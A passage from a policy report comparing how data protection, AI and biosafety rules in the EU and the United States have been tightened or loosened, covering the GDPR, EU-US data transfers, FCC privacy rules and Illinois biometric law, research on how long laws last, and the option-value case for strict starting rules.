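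Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover every customer, and bipartisan bills are before the House and the Senate. Such a law would be harder for a later president to discard than the November policy. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. That term begins in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills then.

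## Data protection in the EU and the United States

A president can rewrite most US rules on pathogen research because they are conditions on grants. Power over data protection is spread among legislatures, regulators and courts, and the people who loosened a rule were often not those who had tightened it.

### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The EU's first general data protection law was a 1995 directive that required each country to write its own law to a common standard. Companies needed a lawful reason to use personal data, and people could see and correct what a company held about them. Each country set its own penalties, and most were low.

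The European Commission proposed a single, stricter law in January 2012. Companies lobbied hard against parts of it, and members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from internet companies. Parliament backed a strict text in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) passed in April 2016, 51 months after the Commission's proposal, and has applied since May 2018. It covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or track them. Companies must normally report a data breach within 72 hours, and regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

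Enforcement became much stricter after 2018, while those provisions stayed the same. A multinational answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, which for Meta, Google and TikTok is Ireland. In December 2020 the Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000, its first fine for a large technology company in a cross-border case. The same month it proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, made the Irish regulator recalculate the fine. The final amount, set in 2021, was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. The offences differed, so the fines are not a precise measure, but a company that judged its risk only by the text of the law would have missed most of the tightening.

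### The amendment proposed in November 2025

The Commission proposed loosening the GDPR in the same package that delayed part of the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists the proposed changes. The Council, which represents national governments, accepted some and rejected others.

| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Keeps the present definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes |
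| Training and running AI | A company can rely on its "legitimate interest" and need not ask for consent | Agrees, and refers to the existing right to object |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion, that remains in AI training sets | Allowed under conditions | Allowed, with new safeguards |
| Data breaches | Companies report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours, through one EU portal | Wants national portals |
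| Cookies | Websites must obey a choice that the user makes once, in the browser | Rejects this, but exempts more cookies from consent |

The Commission would also let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests for personal data that they judge abusive.

The new definition of personal data would have mattered most. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with numbers, keeps the key that links them, and sends the records to a research company that cannot obtain the key. Under the proposal, the records would still be personal data for the hospital but not for the company, so the GDPR would not apply to the company's use of them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this change decides whether the GDPR applies at all.

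Rijo describes the definition as putting into law a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that such coded data need not be personal "in all cases and for every person". In February 2026 the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announced a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The two regulators said the proposed definition went well beyond the ruling and urged legislators to reject it. Within weeks, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked Council draft had dropped the new definition, and the member governments kept it out.

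The Council rejected the AI clause in a draft of 15 April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision as final. The clause was back by October under a different article number.

None of these amendments is law yet. The Council announced its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. The two can negotiate only after that. Germany had opposed the browser setting for cookies and wanted websites to be able to ask users again sooner, so its vote does not mean it wanted stricter rules throughout.

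Parliament could still make the proposal looser or stricter. Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, describes a June draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee that would delete several of the proposed relaxations. A later joint draft with the industry committee kept most of that draft's GDPR safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. noyb's *Ranking* scored them and found that the European People's Party, the largest group, pushed hardest for looser rules. noyb is a campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, so the scores reflect its view of what counts as loosening.

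The AI half of the package is already law, partly because it had an August 2026 deadline. The GDPR half has no such deadline, because if legislators do nothing, companies will keep following the rules they have followed since 2018.

### What simplification would save, and for whom

Businesses say the GDPR costs too much for what it achieves. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports the Commission's estimate that the data half of the package would save at least €1 billion a year, plus €1 billion in one-off costs. The yearly saving averages about €33 for each of the EU's roughly 30 million businesses, though it would be spread very unevenly.

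Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors found a larger loss when they tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Losing some of those apps may have been a good thing because they misused data, but the fall in new ones suggests that the law also discouraged useful products. Business groups therefore want more than the Council has offered. Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package was a step in entirely the wrong direction.

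The strongest argument for AI developers concerns sensitive data. The GDPR forbids processing information about a person's health, religion or politics unless an exception applies. The billions of web pages used to train a model will include blog posts in which people mention their diabetes, for example, and no filter can remove every such sentence. Under a strict reading, the whole training run could be unlawful because of data the developer never wanted. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally, along with the clause on legitimate interest. The regulators also welcomed an exception for such data, but asked for a clearer limit and for safeguards throughout a model's life.

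Privacy advocates are much less convinced by the case for legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* calls the Council's text "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically let companies use old chats and social media posts, including those of people who were never their customers. noyb adds that the right to object is not a new safeguard, because it would apply anyway. It also expects American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data and can afford to train the largest models, which undermines the argument that the change would help Europe compete.

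The clause's effect depends on whether it keeps the balancing test. A company that relies on legitimate interest today must weigh its purpose against the effect on the people concerned, and may fail the test. The EDPB said in 2024 that AI developers could sometimes pass, so it considers a special clause unnecessary. The clause would mostly confirm existing law if companies must still apply the test case by case. But if it presumes that they pass, as noyb reads it, it would remove the main protection for anyone who has not consented.

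The right to see one's data has benefits that paperwork savings do not measure. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights at work, and Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The regulators also objected to part of this change, saying that a request should not count as abusive just because the person has a purpose other than data protection.

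### Transfers to the United States

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, which lets organizations send data there without further permission. It has made three such decisions for American companies that promise to follow certain privacy principles.

| Arrangement | In force | Protection against US surveillance |
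|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | Almost none |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | An ombudsperson in the State Department handles complaints |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | A review court inside the US government can give intelligence agencies binding orders |

In 2013 Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook could not protect his data in the United States, citing Snowden's revelations. His complaint led the Court of Justice to strike down Safe Harbour, and five years later the court struck down Privacy Shield. Both times it found that American surveillance law did not give Europeans adequate protection or a proper remedy (WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025)). After each ruling the Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement.

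The judges tightened the rules and EU and US officials loosened them again because the two groups faced different pressures. The judges had to decide whether one person's rights had been breached, and they could annul a decision without working out how thousands of companies would manage. The officials had to keep trade going. They took nine months to replace Safe Harbour and almost three years to replace Privacy Shield. Even so, one of the three arrangements has been in force for about 86% of the time since July 2000.

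Data also continued to flow during the gaps. Most companies switched to standard contracts, in which the recipient promises to protect the data, although a contract cannot stop an intelligence agency from accessing it. The Irish regulator did not order Meta to stop its transfers until May 2023, almost three years after the court had struck down Privacy Shield. It imposed the €1.2 billion fine at the same time, but only because other regulators had overruled it. Meta had five months to stop the transfers, but never did, because the Commission approved the new framework within two months.

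The cycle still left Europeans somewhat better protected, since each replacement added a remedy that the last one lacked. But those remedies depend on American executive action. President Biden limited surveillance and provided for the review court in an October 2022 order that any president can revoke. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees how intelligence agencies treat privacy, leaving it without a quorum. The Commission had relied partly on that board when it approved the framework. The text of the Commission's decision has not changed, but the protection it provides may have weakened through drift.

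The courts have not yet settled whether the framework is lawful. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of his country's data protection authority, challenged it in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. According to Baker McKenzie, it accepted that the review court could check bulk collection afterwards. The judges assessed American law as it stood when the Commission approved the framework in 2023. They said that if that law changes, the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its decision (Engadget, *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*).

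Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to annul the framework (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in January 2026, and such cases often take well over a year. Nash considers the framework politically fragile because the Court has not ruled on it and US policy may change (*The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, 2025).

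Courts do not always tighten data protection. EU judges sided with looser readings on two consecutive days, first when Latombe lost his case and then when they ruled that coded data is not always personal.

### Fifty senators to cancel, sixty to restore

In October 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, adopted privacy rules for internet providers. A provider can see which sites a customer visits. The rules would have required providers to get permission before using or selling that history, to protect the data, and to report breaches. Providers objected that Google and Facebook, which the FCC did not regulate, could collect similar information under weaker rules.

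Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to cancel the rules the following spring, before most of them had taken effect.

1. An agency sends each new rule to both chambers of Congress before the rule takes effect.
2. For roughly 60 days of session, members can use a fast procedure to reject it. If a rule arrives near the end of a session, the next session gets a fresh period.
3. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee. Debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot block it with a filibuster, and a simple majority is enough.
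4. The president signs the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto.
5. The rule loses all effect. The agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form", or adopt a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later statute specifically authorises it.

A president will normally veto an attempt to cancel rules that their own appointees have just made, so the Congressional Review Act is most useful after the presidency changes party. Congress had used it successfully only once before 2017, but used it to cancel 16 rules in President Trump's first two years.

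The Senate voted 50 to 48 and the House 215 to 205 to overturn the FCC's privacy rules, and Trump signed the resolution in April 2017. Because Congress used the Congressional Review Act, the FCC can't restore the rules without a new statute, and an ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. If the FCC had repealed the rules itself, a later majority on the commission could have restored them without Congress.

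An agency's power to bring back parts of a cancelled rule depends on what "substantially the same" means. In December 2023 the FCC adopted breach-reporting rules for phone companies that resembled one part of the cancelled 2016 order, and telecom groups sued. The agency argued that partial overlap was not enough to block a new rule (Broadband Breakfast's *ISPs Say 1996 Law Blocks FCC's New Data Breach Rules*). In August 2025 a divided federal appeals court agreed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the majority compared the new rules with the whole 2016 order, of which breach reporting was only one part.

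TechFreedom, a group that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, argued for the stricter reading in its *Amicus Brief Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC En Banc* (2025). Its objection has some force, because an agency that could always restore one part of a cancelled rule might restore ten parts one at a time. But if one shared part were enough to block a new rule, Congress could permanently bar an agency from making rules on a whole subject by cancelling a long rule that touched on it.

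But the court also held that companies can sue over whether a later rule breaches the bar, as Public Citizen's *Sixth Circuit rejects challenges to FCC data breach rule* explains. An agency that wanted to restore the browsing rules would therefore have to defend them in court. Restoring them would also be harder because the 2016 rules depended on the FCC being able to regulate internet providers as it regulates phone companies, and the same appeals court ruled in a different case in January 2025 that it cannot.

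The Act can also make stricter rules harder to undo. In 2021 Congress used it to cancel a Trump-era rule that had loosened limits on methane from oil and gas sites. That restored the stricter limits and barred the environment agency from loosening them again in substantially the same way. So the Act favours whoever wins the first vote after a change of government. In the privacy case, states restored part of the lost protection. Maine passed a law in 2019 that requires internet providers to get consent before they use or sell a customer's browsing history.

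### Fingerprints in Illinois

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers worried about who would buy their data. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting their fingerprints or face scans and how long it will keep them, and must get their written consent. It can't sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

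Almost nobody sued before 2015. Then lawyers noticed how many employers used fingerprint clocks and how many websites scanned faces in photographs. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and the number of cases rose sharply. Facebook settled one for $650 million. The first case to reach a jury concerned truck drivers' fingerprints at the railway company BNSF. In 2022 the judge awarded $228 million, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 violations, but later ordered a new trial on the amount, and the company settled for $75 million. The legislature had not made the duties any stricter since 2008.

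In February 2023 the same court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation. A worker who scans a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, makes 5,000 scans in the five years for which people can sue, which comes to $5 million at $1,000 per scan. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The judges said trial courts could award less and suggested that the legislature reconsider the policy.

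Illinois loosened its biometric privacy law in August 2024, within eighteen months of a state supreme court ruling against White Castle. A person can now recover only once for repeated collection of the same fingerprint by the same company using the same method. Under this cap, White Castle's workers could get at most $9.5 million in total for negligent collection, or $47.5 million for reckless collection. The amendment also let companies obtain consent by electronic signature, but they must still inform people and get their consent, and people can still sue. Federal judges in Illinois disagreed about whether the cap applied to lawsuits already under way.

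The amendment greatly loosened the law compared with the 2023 ruling, but it mostly restored the position in 2022, when many lawyers assumed that each person had one claim. A company with a few workers may now find it cheaper to risk a lawsuit than to comply, but a large employer that is sued could still owe a lot of money.

Who can enforce a law may matter as much as the size of the penalty. Texas law has imposed similar duties since 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue, and none did until 2022. Two years later, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion.

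## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Few other rules have come as close to returning to an earlier position as the Illinois biometric law. Times in the table run from when a change was proposed, or from the event that prompted it, to when it was adopted. A dash means there is no comparable change or date.

| Rule | Who can change it | Time to tighten | Time to loosen | Usual trigger | Net direction so far | Can anyone undo the effects? |
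|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | The company's board | Under 3 months, in practice only | About 1 year | Incidents; thresholds coming close | Looser text, stricter practice | Mostly, unless someone steals a model |
| Other developers' frameworks | Each company | Days to weeks at OpenAI, in practice only | – | Incidents; competition | Mostly looser text, stricter practice at OpenAI | Mostly, unless someone steals a model |
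| US controls on computers and encryption | President | – | 5 months to 3½ years | Faster products; foreign rivals | Looser | No, once software spreads |
| US controls on AI chips | Commerce Department, under the president | From one letter to 3 years | 5 weeks to 3 months | Redesigned chips; trade talks; lobbying | Wider scope, but faster chips allowed | Not for delivered chips |
| EU AI Act | Commission, Parliament and Council | 38 months for the Act, under 8 for new bans | Under 8 months | New technology; missing standards; economic worries | Looser since 2024 | Mostly, but products sold early stay exempt |
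| 2023 US order on AI | President | One signature | One signature | Change of president | Looser | Yes |
| Colorado's AI Act | Legislature and governor | – | 24 months | Lobbying before the start date | Looser | Yes |
| California's law on frontier AI | Legislature and governor | 12 months from veto to new law | – | Expert advice; incidents | Tighter | Yes |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | NIH director | 23 months | 30 months | Scientists' alarm, then evidence of safety | Looser | Not if an organism escapes |
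| EU rules on modified crops | Commission, Parliament and Council; courts interpret | At once, by withholding approvals | Almost 3 years | Food scares; a court ruling; pressure from breeders | Mixed | Not fully, if plants spread |
| US rule on modified crops | Agriculture Department; courts | 4½ years, through a court | Over 15 years | Industry requests; a lawsuit | Little change | Not for 99 exempted plants |
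| US funding rules on dangerous pathogens | White House and funding agencies | Months | 38 months | Accidents; COVID-19; change of president | Tighter | Not if a pathogen escapes |
| US screening of DNA orders | White House | 18 months | – | New technology; incidents | Tighter | Not for DNA already sold |
| GDPR | Commission, Parliament and Council | 51 months | Over 12 months, unfinished | Snowden's leaks; costs to business | Tighter | Not for data already copied |
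| EU–US data transfers | Commission; courts | 2 to 5 years, through courts | 9 months to 3 years | Lawsuits; trade | A cycle, slightly tighter | Not for data already sent |
| FCC privacy rules | FCC; Congress | – | About 6 months | Change of president | Looser | Only through a new statute |
| Illinois biometric law | Legislature; courts | One ruling | 18 months | Lawsuits | Close to its 2022 position | Not for settlements already paid |

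By this rough count, eight rules have loosened overall, five have tightened, and four are mixed or back near where they started. These results don't fit a ratchet toward either looser or tighter rules.

The net direction is the least certain entry, because people who cut a rule often add something at the same time. *Giving less by doing more?* (Knill 2014) calls this "expansionary dismantling". In its data on unemployment benefits in 18 OECD countries from 1976 to 2000, new measures went together with cuts in the share of lost wages that benefits replaced. The paper argues that the additions compensate the losers and make the cuts harder to see. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite similarly added new reports and made the duty to pause much weaker. That doesn't show that Anthropic meant to hide anything, and it publicly explained why it made the change.

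### What predicts the direction?

The number of veto points does not explain very well how fast a rule changes, and it explains even less well whether the rule is loosened or tightened. Three EU institutions amended the AI Act in under eight months because a deadline was approaching, while the US Agriculture Department, which needed far fewer consents, spent more than fifteen years revising its crop rule. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) followed EU environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly singled out for cuts between 1992 and 2014. The EU cut some of them, left many as they were and expanded others. Gravey and Jordan draw on an older argument about welfare states that having more participants creates more chances to block a cut, but can also help people who want one, because voters are less sure whom to blame.

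Rules look most vulnerable before they take effect. The EU's high-risk duties, Colorado's AI Act, most of the FCC's privacy rules and the 2024 pathogen policy were all loosened before anyone had to comply. Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress or the courts repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, some before they took effect. Scheffler traces this partly to trade-offs between getting a law enacted and making it hard to undo. A late start date probably involves such a trade-off, since it makes a law easier to accept but gives opponents longer to attack it. However, the GDPR was not weakened in the two years between its passage and its application, and the encryption controls and the NIH guidelines were loosened after they had been in force for years.

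How easily a rule can be loosened also depends on who bears its burden. Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is usually hard because a law's beneficiaries are a concentrated group that will fight to keep it, as with subsidies or pensions. With safety rules, it is mostly the burden that is concentrated, and a company that writes its own framework bears that burden itself. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these frameworks, keeps finding that companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

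But the burden a rule imposes does not by itself explain several cases. Virologists bear most of the burden of the pathogen rules and have mostly lost the disputes over them. Major DNA suppliers support compulsory screening even though it costs them money. The EU delayed duties on ordinary businesses but kept those on the richest AI developers.

Incidents preceded much of the tightening, including California's latest proposals, OpenAI's slowdown and the 2014 pause in pathogen research. But tightening doesn't require an incident, since biologists paused their own experiments in 1974 without an accident. Incidents also don't always lead to tightening. Congress has passed no AI statute in response to the attack on Hugging Face, and many American states weakened their public health powers after a pandemic.

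AI developers seem to care a great deal about whether rules also bind their rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that some of the four companies that retreated from their pause pledges cited conditions that depend on competitors. American software companies made much the same complaint about encryption controls in the 1990s. But Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties would have covered every company selling in those markets, and legislators loosened them anyway. And Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in 2026 even though their competitors were free to carry on.

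Courts tightened more of these rules than they loosened, but they can act only when someone sues. EU judges have also sometimes chosen the looser reading of data protection law. Judges rarely abandon their own rulings. *The Hazards of Precedent* examines about 50,000 opinions that the Illinois Supreme Court issued between 1819 and 2005, of which 413, or under 1%, have since been overturned. Judges were probably just as unlikely to overturn the Illinois ruling on fingerprint scans, but that didn't protect it from the legislature. Courts have so far had little to do with the AI rules, though California's suit against OpenAI could change that.

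Cost and incidents together explain the cases better than any single factor. Companies that bear the cost of a rule tend to get it loosened in periods without incidents and to face tighter rules after an incident. This pattern doesn't explain the pathogen rules of 2025, which owed as much to a new president as to a pandemic that had begun five years earlier.

### How long orders, laws and programmes last

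Seventeen rules are too few to give reliable rates, but political scientists and lawyers have studied much larger samples.

| Instrument | Sample | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| US executive orders | Nearly 6,500, from 1937 to January 2021 | About 25% revoked |
| US federal programmes | 2,059, created 1971–2003 | 4–5% a year changed or ended in their first decade |
| US federal agencies | 426, created 1946–97 | 59% ended by the close of 1997 |
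| Laws in France, Hungary, Italy and Britain | 2,660, passed 2006–12 | 22% amended by the end of 2012 |

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live and what shortens their lives. How long an order lasted depended on its own features and on the later political climate.

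In records that run to January 2021, presidents revoked about a quarter of executive orders. That share overstates political reversals, because Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, most of them obsolete. Leaving aside ceremonial orders, the chance of revocation during the next presidential term is about 11%, and it is roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party. By that standard, the revocation of the 2023 order on AI after fifteen months was unlikely. The order was unusually prominent, though, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

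Federal programmes change more often than their reputation suggests. William Howell and Christopher Berry examined all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found more cuts, alterations and terminations when control of Congress switched parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a programme has a 4–5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 34–40% would change or end within the decade.

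*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies created since 1946 had gone by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis gives 62%. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so the average rate was about 3.8% a year. Political turnover was one of the main causes. But an agency's work seldom ends with it, because another agency usually takes over its functions. The US AI Safety Institute loosely fits this description, since it changed its name and emphasis in 2025 and went on testing models.

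Two studies seem to disagree about how easily statutes can be amended. Cross (2025), in *The Amended Statute*, counts nearly half a million amendments to federal statutes since the founding of the United States, and more than 8,000 a year now. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, describes framework laws such as the Sherman Antitrust Act as very hard to amend, and says polarisation is making them harder to amend. Both can be right if Congress amends thousands of clauses a year but leaves the core of its most important laws alone.

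Outright repeal is harder. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, used old newspapers and reference books to compile the major repeals from 1877 to 2012, because no government publication lists them. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just regained power after a long time in the minority. Ragusa reports that over a sixty-year period, bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. A law is also much less likely to be repealed once it is ten years old. He and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so legislators may not remove a strict rule even after learning that it is unnecessary.

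European laws seem to become stable sooner. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, tracked laws passed in four countries between 2006 and 2012 and found that the risk of a first amendment was highest in the first 20 to 30 months, then fell steeply. The two AI statutes fit this pattern closely. The EU signed its amendment almost 25 months after it signed the AI Act, and Colorado replaced its law after 24 months. Older rules fit it less well. Illinois did not loosen its biometric law for 16 years, and the EU took 25 years to relax its 2001 law on genetically modified crops.

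When Brenner and Fazekas counted every amendment and not just the first, the monthly risk of amendment stayed roughly level, so an early amendment doesn't mean a law will be left alone afterwards. They also found that laws with a published impact assessment were first amended at a 32–42% lower rate, though this may be because governments do more careful work on laws they expect to keep.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant American laws last longer in their original form when a strong, unified coalition passes them than when a diverse one does. The AI Act, which needed votes from most of the European Parliament's parties and the consent of many national governments, is consistent with that finding. Maltzman and Shipan also note that an amendment can strengthen or weaken a law. Most of this research counts changes without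 recording their direction, so it is much better evidence about how long rules last unchanged than about whether they become looser or tighter.

### Unstable rules and true ratchets

A rule that can be loosened quickly can often be tightened quickly too. In the 1980s President Reagan stopped American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Bill Clinton lifted the restriction, and every change of party in the White House since then has reversed the policy again. The rule has moved back and forth rather than steadily towards loosening, though someone who looked only at January 2009 or January 2021, when it was lifted, could miss this.

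In the two-state model, a rule with a 4% yearly chance of switching in either direction is strict half the time, and so is a rule with a 50% chance. The first goes 25 years between switches on average and the second goes two, and the AI chip controls are much closer to the second.

Maltzman and Shipan reason that companies won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind or revise. If so, a strict rule that nobody expects to last may achieve little even while it is in force.

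Even when the same people can both tighten and loosen a rule, one change can take longer than the other. US officials imposed the 2014 pause in pathogen research much faster than they lifted it, and Anthropic's leaders tightened their practice faster than they had loosened their policy.

The true exceptions are rules that the law or the physical world makes harder to change in one direction than the other. The clearest legal example is the Congressional Review Act's bar on reissuing a cancelled rule. Congress is using the Act more often, and The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) counts a record 22 cancellations in 2025.

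Other legal exceptions arise because the strict rule applies if nobody acts. The EU's high-risk duties will start in December 2027 unless three institutions agree on another delay, and a modified crop stays off the European market until officials approve it. By contrast, a company can stop honouring a voluntary pledge without anyone's consent.

Physical obstacles are stronger because no vote can remove them. Nobody can recall delivered chips, encryption software, an escaped virus or the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In all these examples, the effects of a permissive period are hard to undo, but strict rules can also have permanent effects. In 2015 President Obama ordered police forces to return some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles. They did so within six months, and the government scrapped much of it. In Michigan, soldiers blew up the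 old vehicles in target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but police forces could not get the destroyed equipment back.

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in executive orders in general. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that released, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of the rest. A successor gains less from revoking an order that has already been carried out.

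A rule can also outlast its author by creating supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a model in which a president's order strengthens a weak interest group, which then reduces opposition to the policy. AI auditors could become such a group. Illinois now requires large developers to buy independent audits, and the firms that sell them will have a commercial reason to defend the requirement.

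### Rules that never changed or never existed

A poor choice of cases can make it look as if there is a ratchet. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended, which made agencies look almost permanent. Lewis points out that Kaufman's method left out every agency created after 1923 and ended before 1973.

The rules on AI, biology and privacy have the opposite bias, because the best-known cases are the ones that changed. Five of the twelve developers with a safety framework had never revised it by September 2026, and historians rarely write about executive orders that presidents leave alone. A fairer sample would probably make rules look harder to change in either direction. It might also alter the count of eight loosenings to five tightenings. That count also depends on how the cases are divided, and splitting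 the controls on computers and encryption into two rows would make it nine to five.

Most AI rules are also less than four years old. A rule with a 4% yearly chance of being loosened has an 85% chance of going four years without being loosened, so we can infer little from its survival so far. Political turnover is among the most consistent predictors of reversal in the American studies, and the White House has changed hands only once since the first AI chip controls in 2022.

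Rules that nobody adopted leave the least evidence. DeepSeek and Mistral are not among the twelve developers with a published framework, and both received an F for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet a count of weakened promises would include nothing from either company. This missing evidence matters most for the claim that a weak start can never be repaired, since the evidence for that claim would be mostly laws that did not pass. California's SB 1047 is easy to study because the legislature sent it to the governor, who had to give reasons for his veto. A bill that dies in committee or is never written leaves no such explanation.

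## Choosing a strict or a permissive starting rule

A government that sets rules for a new technology before it understands the danger can leave a dangerous technology uncontrolled or restrict a harmless one. The better starting rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how long it would last. A mistake lasts longer when the rule is hard to change, so the choice also depends on how easily the government can tighten or loosen the rule later.

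David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by 1960 developers had built the suburbs. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could recognize as mistakes and reverse at low cost.

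Winter and Bullock see the same dilemma in AI. Their example of acting too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they think governments can't simply wait, because hiring scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

### The case for a strict start

Some harms are permanent, whereas a government that delays approval can still grant it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

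Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are published. If the model is safe, publishing it is worth 10. There is a 20% chance it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does 30 of harm. Publishing today is therefore worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would cut the benefit from 10 to 9. A developer who waits will publish only a safe model, so waiting is worth 7.2 on average (0.8 × 9). The ordinary test leads to the wrong choice because it compares publishing now only with never publishing.

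Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof of the general result. Let *A* be the future value of going ahead and *B* the future value of holding back, both uncertain today. Someone who chooses after learning the values gets the larger of the two each time. Someone who chooses beforehand gets only the larger of the two averages. The average of the larger value is never less than the larger average:

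E[max(*A*, *B*)] ≥ max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The difference is the option value, which does not depend on anyone being unusually afraid of risk. Fisher also shows that it is equivalent to the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment, which works like an option to buy shares.

Waiting isn't always best. If the year of testing taught the developer nothing, waiting would be worth only 1.2 (0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30), which is less than publishing at once. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point and adds that both choices can be irreversible. Money spent on preventing climate change can't be recovered if the danger proves small, and warming that isn't prevented is permanent. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forests' value.

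Supporters of a strict start for AI often add that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles much. They argue that authoritarian states would probably continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, an unlimited loss is possible under either rule, and the choice depends on which rule makes it more likely.

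### The case for a permissive start

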